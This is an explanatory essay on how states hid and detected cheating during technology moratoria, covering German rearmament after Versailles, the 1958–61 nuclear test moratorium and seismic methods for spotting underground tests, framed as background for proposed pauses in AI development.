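# Secret breakout during technology moratoria: how cheating was hidden, how it was found, and what carries over to AI

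## What a secret breakout is, and what it takes to detect one

Governments and scientists have several times agreed to stop work on a technology they thought dangerous. The nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in 1958, a 1972 treaty banned biological weapons, and in 1974 biologists paused certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms. Many parties kept their word, but some secretly continued or secretly prepared to start again, as the Soviet Union did before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. The 2026 proposals to slow AI development face the same difficulty, because each party would want to know that the others had really stopped.

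A moratorium is an agreed or declared pause in an activity, often voluntary and without a treaty. A ban is a prohibition meant to last, and it usually rests on a treaty or a law. Breakout means leaving either kind of restraint to gain the capability it exists to prevent. In a secret breakout, the party hides the forbidden work or the preparation for it. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties are keeping to an agreement.

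Politicians often say "moratorium" when they mean a ban. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper by Robert Cook-Deegan for an American commission considering human cloning, reserves the word for a suspension of activity while people work something out. His classic example is the gene-splicing pause, during which scientists wrote safety rules. He called other so-called moratoria "a ban I don't want to call a ban". The US Congress denied federal money to human embryo research through funding laws that expire every year, so the refusal looked temporary, though its supporters meant it to last. Federal rules also required an ethics board to approve research on in vitro fertilisation, and when the government let the board lapse in 1980, federal funding for that research stopped without an announced ban.

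The difference affects how tempting it is to cheat. Scientists who expect a pause to end lose little by waiting. Cook-Deegan thought scientists would have broken the gene-splicing rules more often if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible. But a temporary pause also gives everyone a legitimate reason to be ready for the day it ends, and to outsiders that readiness looks much like preparation for breakout.

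### What there is to hide

A cheater may hide the forbidden act, the preparation for it, or work that stays just within the rules. Germany hid all three after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) cut its army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft and submarines. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) traces how the army and the arms firms got round these terms.

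The forbidden act is the easiest part of a secret breakout to recognise. From 1925, designers from the arms maker Krupp, working under a false name, drew up tanks that they listed as light, medium and heavy "tractors". Secret production of prototypes began in 1926.

Preparation is harder to judge because much of it is dual use, with both permitted and forbidden purposes. The War Ministry secretly paid for private flying, and the airline Lufthansa, founded in 1926, gave cover for training military pilots. By 1934 the navy had smuggled the frames and parts of twelve submarines into its base at Kiel, ready to be assembled. Preparation may not even breach a moratorium, since a country that has promised only not to test a bomb can still build a test site.

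Work that a treaty only just permits can be done openly. Krupp developed guns and tanks at plants it owned in Sweden and the Netherlands, and the Treaty of Versailles did not explicitly forbid German-owned firms to make arms abroad. An inspector who knew everything about these plants might still have had no violation to report. The treaty also required soldiers to enlist for twelve years, so that Germany could not pass large numbers of men through the ranks. The army used the long service to turn its 100,000 men into the disciplined core of a much larger force that it could build later.

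### How cheating comes to light

Most forbidden activities leave a signature, a trace that an outsider can observe, such as seismic waves, heat or purchases. Remote monitoring uses satellites, seismographs or signals interception to detect these traces from outside a country's territory. The American–Soviet arms treaties of the 1970s relied on it, and in the main ones each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide forbidden activities from it. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* recounted in 1988 that Gerard Smith, who negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, had testified that he would take remote monitoring over on-site inspection if he had to choose. He worried that inspections could raise ambiguities.

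On-site inspection is a visit by outside inspectors to a place where breaches might occur. Its value depends heavily on the host's cooperation. Allied inspectors in Germany had the right to go anywhere in the country as often as they liked. But the Allies had also asked for a German liaison committee to coordinate the work, and the German army put an opponent of the treaty in charge of it. Liaison officers blocked or delayed visits, often citing safety, and sites nearly always had warning of "surprise" inspections. For most of 1923, Germany refused to accept French and Belgian inspectors at all. Inspection rights can also expire. The 1987 INF Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, had no end date, but its inspections stopped in May 2001. The United States became aware of a Russian violation only after 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020).

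Records can also reveal a hidden programme, because it still has to buy equipment and use up materials, and suppliers, customs offices and accountants keep lists. Accidents and journalists have exposed secret work too. An escape of anthrax did so in the Soviet Union in 1979. In September 1977, Nicholas Wade, a reporter at *Science*, revealed that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had broken the American gene-splicing rules early that year. The laboratory had destroyed the material some six months before his report. More facts came out nearly two decades later, in a lawsuit over a patent.

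Insiders can also expose a programme by defecting, leaking or reporting it. In 1995 an Iraqi defector revealed the true extent of a nuclear weapons programme that inspectors had been investigating for four years. Journalists often depend on insiders, so a single exposure may involve several channels.

Several weak methods of detection are more likely to expose a secret project together than any one of them is alone. If satellites, purchase records and insiders each independently had a 1% chance of exposing a project in a given month, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99³, or just under 3%.

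### Detection in time

Timely detection means discovering a violation early enough for others to act before the cheater gains its advantage. Finding it later is of limited use. American officials built this requirement into their definition of effective verification. In the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the CIA's deputy director told senators that the purpose was to detect any militarily significant breach of the INF Treaty in time to respond.

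Suppose a hidden project has a 3% chance of being discovered each month. It stays hidden for t months with probability 0.97^t, so the chance of discovery by month t is 1 − 0.97^t, or about 31% after one year and 67% after three.

Whether a 3% monthly chance of detection is enough depends on how long the project takes. A cheater who needs one year finishes undetected about seven times in ten, while one who needs three years does so one time in three. The other parties also need time to respond. If that takes six months, they must find the one-year project in its first six months, and they have only a 17% chance of doing so. The same delay lowers their chance of finding the three-year project in time from 67% to 60%. To have a 90% chance of finding a one-year project before it ends, monitors would need to raise the monthly chance of detection from 3% to about 17%.

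An agreement can therefore improve timely detection without better monitoring, by making breakout slower. Destroying stockpiles and dismantling factories slows breakout because the cheater must rebuild them first. The constant 3% is a simplification, since a project becomes easier to notice as it hires more people and puts up more buildings, and harder to notice if inspectors leave.

In 1977 an advisory group proposed numerical values for these ideas to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear material. The values covered how much missing material matters, how quickly inspectors should notice the loss, how likely they should be to notice it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* stresses that the group offered the values as provisional guidelines,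 not requirements.

### False alarms

The fourth of those numbers matters more than it may seem to. If 10 of the 100 parties to an agreement cheat, and a monitoring system flags 80% of cheaters and 10% of honest parties, it will flag 8 cheaters and 9 honest parties. Only 8 of the 17 flagged parties, about 47%, are cheating, even though the system is right about most parties.

This happens because cheating is rare. If only 2 parties in 100 cheated, the same alarm would be right about 14% of the time. The remedy is additional evidence of a different kind. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also pointed to cheating, the probability in the original example would rise from 47% to 88%. This is a strong argument for following a suspicious satellite image with an inspection, provided the inspectors judge the site without relying on the image.

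Past false alarms have ranged from trivial to disastrous. At Harvard in the late 1970s, a request for government records showed that a biologist who openly scorned the gene-splicing rules had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. After a Senate hearing and months of inquiry, investigators concluded that he had followed the rules and that the paperwork had gone missing. The disastrous case was Iraq, which had obstructed inspectors through the 1990s and accounted badly for its old chemical and biological weapons. This strengthened the American and British belief that it still held large stocks. After the 2003 invasion, the occupying forces found that virtually all of the weapons were gone, most of them since soon after the 1991 war. Iraq had broken its duty to disclose, and its accusers took this as proof that it still had the weapons.

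### After detection

Even a correct and timely alarm may change nothing. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, when the debate was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. He argued that a government thinking of cheating will fear the reaction to discovery rather than discovery itself, and will ask whether it can discourage, circumvent or absorb that reaction.

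*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had already considered the possible reactions: world opinion, the political response of the injured country, military steps to restore the earlier balance, and steps that go beyond restoring it. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out how the article judged them. Iklé expected little of world opinion, because its memory is short. He doubted that sanctions would last, since the injured country might not want to endanger its other policies. Merely restoring the balance deters weakly, because the cheater ends up no worse off than if it had never signed. Only a response that leaves the cheater worse off gives it a reason to hold back, but that response requires the injured country to spend money on defence and risk a sharper arms race.

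Whether monitoring deters cheating depends on the penalty as well as the chance of detection. Let G be what the cheater gains if it finishes unseen, L what it loses if others catch it, and p the chance that they do. Cheating is worthwhile, on average, when (1 − p)G is greater than pL. With no penalty, L is zero, and cheating is worthwhile on average whenever there is any chance of finishing unseen. If p is 67%, as in the three-year project, a loss of half of G is enough to deter. If p is 31%, the loss must be more than twice G.

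Germany's rearmament supports Iklé's argument. The German army leased an airfield at Lipetsk in southern Russia from 1925 and tested poison gas with the Red Army near Moscow from 1926. That year the owner of the aircraft maker Junkers, who had lost heavily on a factory outside Moscow, leaked details to members of the German parliament, according to the historian Ian Johnson's *Sowing the Wind* in War on the Rocks. The *Manchester Guardian* printed the story on 3 December, and on 16 December the former head of government Philipp Scheidemann described the army's evasions in parliament. Parliament voted the cabinet out the next day. Johnson, in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, blames the scandal, whereas Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *The Weimar Republic* attributes the vote to a quarrel over coalition partners. A newspaper cable of 20 December, *German Political Crisis*, reported a general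 view that secret arming was now bound to fail. The Allies nevertheless withdrew their inspectors in January 1927, though the inspectors' final report stated that Germany had never disarmed and had never meant to. Johnson describes the international response as "in effect, nothing". After a short pause the two armies expanded Lipetsk and opened a tank school at Kazan. Their joint sites ran until 1933, when Hitler no longer felt the need to hide such work abroad.

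Firmer responses have had more effect. In 1920 the Allies threatened to occupy German territory, and Germany quickly met most of their demands on the size of its army. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, but in 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border. When the treaty was signed, American officials had thought such a breach very unlikely because they were almost certain to detect it. Koch and colleagues argue that the likelihood of detection did not deter the Soviet government, which expected a mild reaction. For six years the United States insisted that the radar be completely dismantled, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev gave way, though an older style of Soviet leader might have held out longer.

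Iklé wrote with two superpowers and one proposed test ban in mind. Roberts points out that later treaties set up standing bodies to handle complaints, which Iklé had not foreseen, but that they also had many more members, and a given violation does not threaten most of them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear breaches, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Accusers must also persuade other governments. In the 1980s the Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological agents, so-called yellow rain, in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many friendly governments, and some of them also came to doubt later American evidence.

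### The cheating that nobody found

The historical record includes only the cheating that someone found. Cook-Deegan allows for this when he writes that no violations of the voluntary gene-splicing pause "are known to have occurred", and that researchers breached the later rules "the two times we know about".

The gap distorts how quickly monitors seem to find cheaters, as well as the count. If 100 secret projects each lasted a year with a 3% monthly risk of detection, and nobody looked into them after they finished, about 31 would come to light, after six months on average. A historian with only those 31 cases would conclude that monitors find cheaters quickly, even though 69 projects had finished undetected.

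Studies of cheating are also biased in the other direction, because they select cases in which somebody cheated. Koch and colleagues admit that critics might call their four cases "a skewed sample", and reply that agreements that nobody violated are rare. Even so, four known violators cannot show how often parties cheat.

Some hidden work surfaces later, when a state loses a war or collapses and its files open. The Allies missed many of Germany's evasions at the time, and Johnson could describe the bases in Russia in detail because he had both German records and the Russian military archive. Few governments have had their files opened to that extent, and for the rest, a clean record is weaker evidence that they complied.

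## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 and how it ended

The Soviet Union openly resumed nuclear testing in 1961, ending the moratorium that had begun in 1958. It announced the tests a day ahead and exploded almost all of the bombs in the open air. It had hidden its preparations, which went on for months while its diplomats discussed a permanent ban in Geneva. As far as anyone has established, it did nothing the moratorium forbade until the last day.

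### What the three governments had promised

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and public alarm about radioactive fallout grew. In March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was stopping its tests on its own. Scientists from East and West met in Geneva that summer to study how to detect tests (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). On 22 August, the day after they finished their report, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American testing for one year if the other two powers did the same. Talks on a permanent ban would open on 31 October. To bring Britain in, Eisenhower agreed to share information on weapon design.

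John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, writes in his foreword to William Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985) that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date for talks but not the moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 20 September and stopped after 3 November, four days after the Americans had finished. *Probable Short-Term Reactions to U.S. Resumption of Nuclear Tests* (1961), an American intelligence estimate since published by the State Department, called these halts "unilateral undertakings".

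The Soviet and American commitments changed in 1959. In August the Soviet government declared that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that the American commitment would lapse at the end of the year, after which the United States would be "free" to resume. It would continue to refrain voluntarily, but from 1960 it promised only to give notice before any test.

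France had not promised to stop testing. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and tested twice more that year. Soviet officials counted France on the Western side because it belonged to NATO, and their government later gave the French tests as one of its reasons for resuming its own.

The Geneva talks never produced a treaty, mainly because the two sides disagreed about on-site inspections. They came closest in the spring of 1960, but in May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the planned summit failed. The moratorium therefore had no agreed text to define a test, limit preparations or set a common period of notice, and no inspector had the right to visit a test site.

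### Whether the Soviet Union was testing in secret

Each side had to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was complying. In March 1961 a panel under the physicist James Fisk assessed the American detection network for the new president, John F. Kennedy. According to the findings, sent with *Letter from Fisk to McCloy*, the network had a 60 to 90% chance of detecting and identifying an explosion of five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT) or more in the lower atmosphere over the Soviet Union. It could detect tremors from larger underground explosions but could not tell them from earthquakes. Any secret testing would therefore probably be underground.

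On 19 April 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser raised the question of Soviet cheating at a meeting of the National Security Council. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, could give no assurance either way, and said it would be a "matter of luck" whether the intelligence agencies detected a small test. Six days later the agencies issued a special estimate on possible Soviet testing during the moratorium, but drew no firm conclusion.

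In July a panel under another physicist, Wolfgang Panofsky, reviewed the evidence again. Its members wrote in the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* that they did not know whether the Soviet Union had secretly tested. Some activity looked suspicious, but it was "equally compatible" with technical work unrelated to testing. The panel thought that the Soviet Union could gain a lead in nuclear weapons after three or four years of extensive underground tests if the United States did none, but judged that a reasonable delay in deciding whether to resume would do no serious harm.

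The Defense Department drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same lack of evidence. In *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (Brown)*, its research director, Harold Brown, agreed that nobody could tell whether the Soviet Union had tested, so "it seems prudent to assume that they may have been doing so". He asked the panel to count its three or four years from when secret testing might have begun, possibly November 1958. By that count, the Soviet Union might already be close to a lead. An editors' note to the letter records that Dulles had told the White House on 3 August that the panel's uncertainty matched the April estimate and that he had nothing important to add.

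Brown's caution is understandable, since underestimating Soviet progress could have done more harm than overestimating it. But under his reasoning the Soviet Union could not earn trust, because he would make the same assumption whether its record was clean or suspicious. Kennedy saw the difficulty. On 8 August he spoke of having to rely publicly on the panel "if we cannot prove that the Soviet Union is not testing", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*.

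Suspicion of secret tests continued after the moratorium ended. In 1962 photo analysts searched for traces of them around the sites of 18 unidentified tremors from the summer of 1961, a task set out in the CIA's *Search for Nuclear Testing in Areas of Seismic Events* (1962). By 1985 Foster, who had sat on Panofsky's panel and supported testing, had written flatly that neither country tested between November 1958 and September 1961. His statement carries some weight because he had little reason to be generous to the Soviet Union, but it cannot rule out an explosion too small for anyone to notice.

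### The breakout

A week after Soviet tests resumed, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet government had made "contingent" preparations at its test sites for many months before deciding to use them. Their assessment, published in the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), guessed that the decision came in late July. It probably came a little earlier. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told weapons scientists on 10 July that tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov objected in a note, and Khrushchev publicly rebuked him.

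The analysts saw both military and political motives for resuming Soviet tests. Soviet commanders wanted to develop warheads to destroy incoming missiles, and lighter, more economical bombs. A Soviet diplomat complained to an American colleague that the United States had tested more often, which was true. The analysts believed that Soviet leaders had at first expected the Americans to resume soon and take the blame, and had to decide whether to resume first once that looked unlikely. The two powers were also in a crisis over West Berlin. A military air show and a larger defence budget had failed to soften the Western position, and tests offered a stronger threat.

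The announcement came on 31 August 1961, on the eve of a conference of neutral countries in Belgrade. The analysts suspected that Moscow wanted to speak before the conference could condemn testing, and that it hoped the shock would make the delegates press for negotiations over Berlin. The first bomb, of roughly 100 kilotons, exploded the next day, and American acoustic sensors detected it almost at once. On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that would need no inspections. Khrushchev rejected it on 9 September, by which time the Soviet Union had tested at least three times.

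Foster counted 45 Soviet explosions in 65 days, 14 of them larger than a megaton, the equivalent of a million tons of TNT. Time's *The Atom* reported more than 50. The analysts had predicted on 7 September that a very large bomb would soon follow, and on 30 October the Soviet Union exploded one of about 50 megatons, despite a United Nations General Assembly resolution urging it not to. Khrushchev's indifference confirmed the doubts Fred Iklé had expressed in January about the power of world opinion.

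The pace of the Soviet tests is the best evidence of long preparation, because a government could hardly assemble the bombs, aircraft and instruments for such a series within a few weeks. By comparison, the United States fired 32 shots in Nevada between September 1961 and June 1962, according to a chronology in the Marshall Islands archive of the human rights group ICAAD.

### Signs that gave no warning

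American officials had several hints before 31 August. Soviet negotiators had stopped making concessions at Geneva in March, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes an April memorandum in which John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, concluded that they meant to avoid a prompt agreement. That summer Khrushchev told McCloy that his military was pressing him, and described 100-megaton bombs as an economical use of his large rockets. McCloy reported this to the National Security Council on 8 August, more than three weeks before the first shot. By late August Kennedy was writing that the Soviet Union had lost interest in an effective treaty.

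None of this showed that tests were imminent. Khrushchev could have been stalling in the negotiations because he intensely disliked inspectors, and talking about huge bombs to frighten the West. It is also unclear how much of the work at the test sites the analysts had noticed before September, since their remark about many months of preparation came afterwards. Even complete evidence would have been ambiguous, since the Soviet Union had reason to keep its sites ready in case the United States resumed testing first, and the United States was keeping a site ready in Nevada.

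Officials were also watching for a different kind of breakout, and the 1961 debate centered on whether the Soviet Union was hiding small underground explosions. Fisk's panel had noted that intelligence sources often gave notice of preparations for Soviet tests before 1958, but it rated their ability to spot preparations for a secret test only "poor-to-good". In January the agencies had predicted that if the Americans resumed testing, Moscow would hold back at first for the sake of propaganda. The open series that the Soviet Union began without any American provocation did not match that expectation.

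Better information could have given a few weeks' notice at most. If Sakharov's date is right, Khrushchev instructed his scientists 52 days before the public announcement. Before that instruction, even a spy in the Kremlin might have found only a plan that depended on events.

### Why the American answer was slow

Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume on 5 September, after learning of the third Soviet explosion. "They had spit in our eye three times", he told his ambassador to the United Nations. He wanted the first American test to be larger than the first Soviet one. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, told him that a large test was impossible before 15 September. The test in Nevada that day had a yield of 2.6 kilotons. The United States did not resume testing in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after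 the Soviet Union did.

Ogle had been scientific deputy to the commanders of the Pacific tests, and the Atomic Energy Commission had asked for his history so that later planners could learn from the episode. He described a steady loss of testing capacity. Joint Task Force 7, the military organisation that ran the Pacific tests, was already weakening in early 1959 and had ceased to exist by 1961. The proving ground at Eniwetok, in the Marshall Islands, also declined. In late 1959 planners worked on being ready to test in Nevada at ninety days' notice, but by the middle of 1960 work there had shifted towards research on seismic detection. When Kennedy wanted atmospheric tests again, the government had to rebuild a task force, arrange to use British-held Christmas Island, and build up facilities on Johnston Island. Foster called the return to testing agonising technically, painful operationally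 and very costly.

Both staff and equipment had dispersed. Less than a year into the moratorium, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory needed test specialists but found that many had moved to other work, so it had to assemble a new team.

Foster believed that the Soviet Union could prepare elaborate tests in secret, whereas the United States was "severely self-constrained". There is some truth in this. American officials argued about resumption in the newspapers, and Panofsky's panel complained that the articles had revealed a great deal about American programmes to the Soviet Union. But Foster was also arguing for the United States to stay ready, and he wrote in 1985, just after the Reagan administration had rejected a Soviet proposal for a new moratorium.

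Unreadiness explains only part of the delay. On 27 October 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers reported that a useful atmospheric test was technically feasible before the end of that month, according to another document in the ICAAD archive. Kennedy did not order one. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, saw no critical need for atmospheric tests, according to *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*. Macmillan wanted another approach to Khrushchev, and Kennedy worried about foreign opinion until the end, asking that a Nevada shot that might produce a photogenic mushroom cloud come last in the series. The United States could probably have managed a single test in the autumn of 1961, but a full Pacific series needed the months of rebuilding that Ogle describes.

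The Soviet Union's gain from testing first is open to dispute. Time reported that Soviet scientists had made great progress and were catching up in small tactical weapons. At a meeting in Bermuda that December, American and British experts agreed that the United States still held the overall advantage, but thought the Soviet Union could overtake it in two or three years if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere. In April 1962 officials judged a Soviet technical breakthrough unlikely and thought the political gains more important. The delay embarrassed Washington, but the United States kept its lead, largely because that lead had been wide in 1958.

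### The experiments at Los Alamos

The United States had its own secret during the moratorium. In June 1959 weapon designers at Los Alamos found that several bombs in service, or about to enter it, might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosive. The military halted some production and tightened its handling rules. Before 1958 the laboratory would have settled the question with nuclear tests. It now proposed "hydronuclear" experiments, which used too little nuclear material for a nuclear explosion. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how these came about.

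The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, wanted his staff to be sure that the work was honest and that the president understood it. Eisenhower decided in September 1959 to go ahead. Officials did not plan to announce this immediately but meant to have a statement ready in case they needed one. In December the Atomic Energy Commission promised that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. On 29 December Eisenhower told the public that "laboratory-type experiments" would continue. Two days later Bradbury received a message that the president had approved and that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test".

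Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments starting in January 1960, and Livermore did a smaller number in Nevada. In the first Los Alamos series, the nuclear energy released never exceeded that of about a thousandth of a pound of explosive. The largest experiment, in June 1961, released as much as four-tenths of a pound. The small American nuclear test of 15 September 1961 was about thirteen million times as powerful as that experiment.

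The experiments showed that one deployed weapon needed a safer design, and by luck the laboratory had already tested such a design before the moratorium. When a bomber later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the conventional explosive in a modified bomb went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt calculate that the risk of a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times greater without the modification. Another weapon had no tested alternative, so its deployment had to wait until full testing resumed.

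Whether the experiments breached the moratorium depends on what counts as a test, and the parties had never agreed on that. Thorn and Westervelt, who worked at Los Alamos, define a nuclear explosion as one whose nuclear energy is at least comparable, gram for gram, with that of ordinary explosive. None of the experiments they describe came close to that. Herbert Scoville, a prominent opponent of testing, also accepted that these were not bomb tests, though he believed, not quite correctly, that they had no nuclear yield at all. The charge of cheating is weak, since Eisenhower had publicly reserved the right to do laboratory work and the experiments could contribute almost nothing to new weapon designs.

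A party can stretch an undefined promise a long way on its own authority. On 8 August 1961 Seaborg argued that the Soviet Union might be allowing itself much larger laboratory explosions, and Kennedy raised the American limit to one ton of TNT, about two thousand times the old one. The Los Alamos programme ended three weeks later without using the new allowance. Khrushchev had told McCloy, while they were discussing chemical explosions, that "it all depends on what you mean by testing". American officials faced the same question when they negotiated a complete test ban under President Jimmy Carter. After long argument, they decided that the ban should permit experiments of up to 100 pounds.

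### Cheating or leaving

Kennedy thought the Soviet Union had cheated. "The Soviet Union prepared to test while we were at the table negotiating", he said. The many months of work at the test sites and the single day of notice support his charge. The strongest point in its favour is that the Soviet government had promised in August 1959 not to resume testing before the Western powers, and neither the United States nor Britain had resumed.

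The Soviet defence is that the moratorium no longer bound anyone. Twenty months earlier, Eisenhower had declared the United States free to test, and France had been testing since February 1960. Nothing forbade a government from preparing to test. American officials were also making plans. In late July 1961 Kennedy approved preparations for tests "not earlier than 1962", and on 8 August he told the National Security Council that the United States should clearly resume fairly soon. The Soviet Union also announced its first test in advance, as Eisenhower had promised to do if the United States resumed testing.

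The argument that French tests released the Soviet Union from its 1959 pledge is weak, because France had never joined the moratorium and its first bombs did little to change the balance between the superpowers. The Soviet Union therefore broke its pledge, but it did so in public, and there is no good evidence that it tested in secret beforehand. Only the preparations were secret, so inspectors looking for hidden explosions would have found nothing to report. A limit on work at test sites would have addressed this danger by making the preparations a violation, and a requirement to give six months' notice would have done so by giving the other side time to catch up.

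The experience hardened American opinion against promises without controls. The State Department's *October 1961* shows that Seaborg opposed a return to an uncontrolled moratorium that month. In November, the Soviet Union proposed an uncontrolled moratorium on underground tests and a ban on all other tests, but the United States and Britain rejected the proposal. In August 1963, the three powers signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it on conditions, and one of the safeguards accompanying the treaty required the United States to stay ready to test in the banned environments.

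## How hidden underground tests are looked for, from 1958 to now

When the scientists met in Geneva in 1958, only one underground nuclear explosion had trapped all its radioactive products, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test that the United States held in Nevada in September 1957. Observers could recognise a test in the air from its sound, radio waves and debris, but they could detect a deeply buried test only from the shaking of the ground. Governments could safely ban underground tests only if seismologists could pick out a small explosion among thousands of earthquakes.

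### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

A buried bomb pushes outwards on the rock about equally in every direction. The push travels through the Earth as a P wave, a pulse of compression that reaches distant instruments before any other seismic wave. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. This produces mainly S waves, which shake the rock sideways and travel more slowly, and strong waves along the Earth's surface. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report to the US Congress, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), explains how analysts use these differences to tell explosions from earthquakes.

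Analysts can rule out many earthquakes by where they start. They class an event as an earthquake if it starts more than 15 kilometres down, because hardly anyone has drilled deeper than 10, or if it starts under the sea and underwater sensors pick up no explosion. For the remaining events, they compare the surface waves with the P waves. In Nevada, earthquakes produced surface waves more than six times as large, on average, as those from explosions with equally strong P waves (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

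The comparison becomes unreliable for small events, because their surface waves may be too weak to measure above the background noise. Analysts also have many more small earthquakes than large ones to rule out, along with mine and quarry blasts. A chemical explosion pushes outwards as a nuclear bomb does, and in theory produces similar signals. In the 1980s about 20 American mines commonly fired charges of around 200 tons. Miners usually split such a charge into a hundred or more small ones and set them off a moment apart, which blurs the signal and helps analysts recognise the blast.

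### The Geneva network

In 1958 seismologists relied on the first movement of the ground to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion should push the ground upwards at every distant station, while an earthquake should pull it downwards at some of them. But the first movement was often too weak to detect above the background noise. Seismologists discovered the value of surface waves only in the 1960s.

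In March 1958 the President's Science Advisory Committee (1958) sent the White House a secret study that called for about 70 observation stations in the Soviet Union and China, and for mobile teams with immediate access to any suspected site. At Geneva the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts worldwide, and thought that existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Western experts objected that a host country could switch a few wires at its own station so that the instruments recorded a push in the ground as a pull.

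The American delegation asked two young physicists, including Harold Brown, who later became the Defense Department's research director, to design an alternative. They calculated that identifying 90% of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion would take some 650 stations. The head of the British delegation, William Penney, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He believed this network would identify 90% of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and American experts at 100.

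The conference recommended a network based on Penney's plan but did not settle who would decide on inspections. The Western side wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to judge each case, with a veto for every member.

The five-kiloton claim rested on poor records of a single explosion, Rainier. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected it no more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording in Alaska, but Richards and Zavales found many wiggles of similar size in the same day's record. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the American hydrogen bomb, complained that the Geneva discussions and the March study had both ignored deliberate evasion. He was right about Geneva but wrong about the March study,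 which had an appendix on concealing underground tests.

### The new data and the big hole

In October 1958, just before the moratorium began, the United States exploded several more bombs under Nevada. On 5 January 1959 its chief negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the results had weakened the Geneva experts' claims. Ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes might resemble an explosion of a given size as the experts had assumed. The network would then identify 90% of events only at about 20 kilotons and above. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions.

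Soviet negotiators refused to consider the data, saying the Americans had not used the seismometers specified at Geneva. They also had stronger objections. Only two of the eight explosions had produced enough data to judge the network by. The American averages included stations 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves, which made the explosions seem smaller than they were.

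Romney's estimate was badly wrong. He counted about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but later seismologists counted about 7,500. (Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in ground motion.) He also assumed that an explosion of magnitude 4.75 had a yield of about 19 kilotons. The yield at that magnitude was later found to be about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s, seismologists could distinguish nearly every earthquake in the Soviet Union and China from a five-kiloton explosion.

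In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised a second problem for the Geneva network. He proposed that a country could weaken the seismic signal of a test by exploding the bomb inside a very large underground cavity, a method now called decoupling. In an ordinary test the blast crushes and permanently deforms the surrounding rock. In a large enough cavity the pressure on the walls is so low that the rock springs back, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that decoupling could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300. A government panel that studied the idea in March thought a factor of ten more likely.

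Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe presented the theory to Soviet scientists late that year. Bethe recalled that they "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", since it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. The Soviet scientists asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade one. They later accepted that the theory was sound but saw no proof that it would work in practice.

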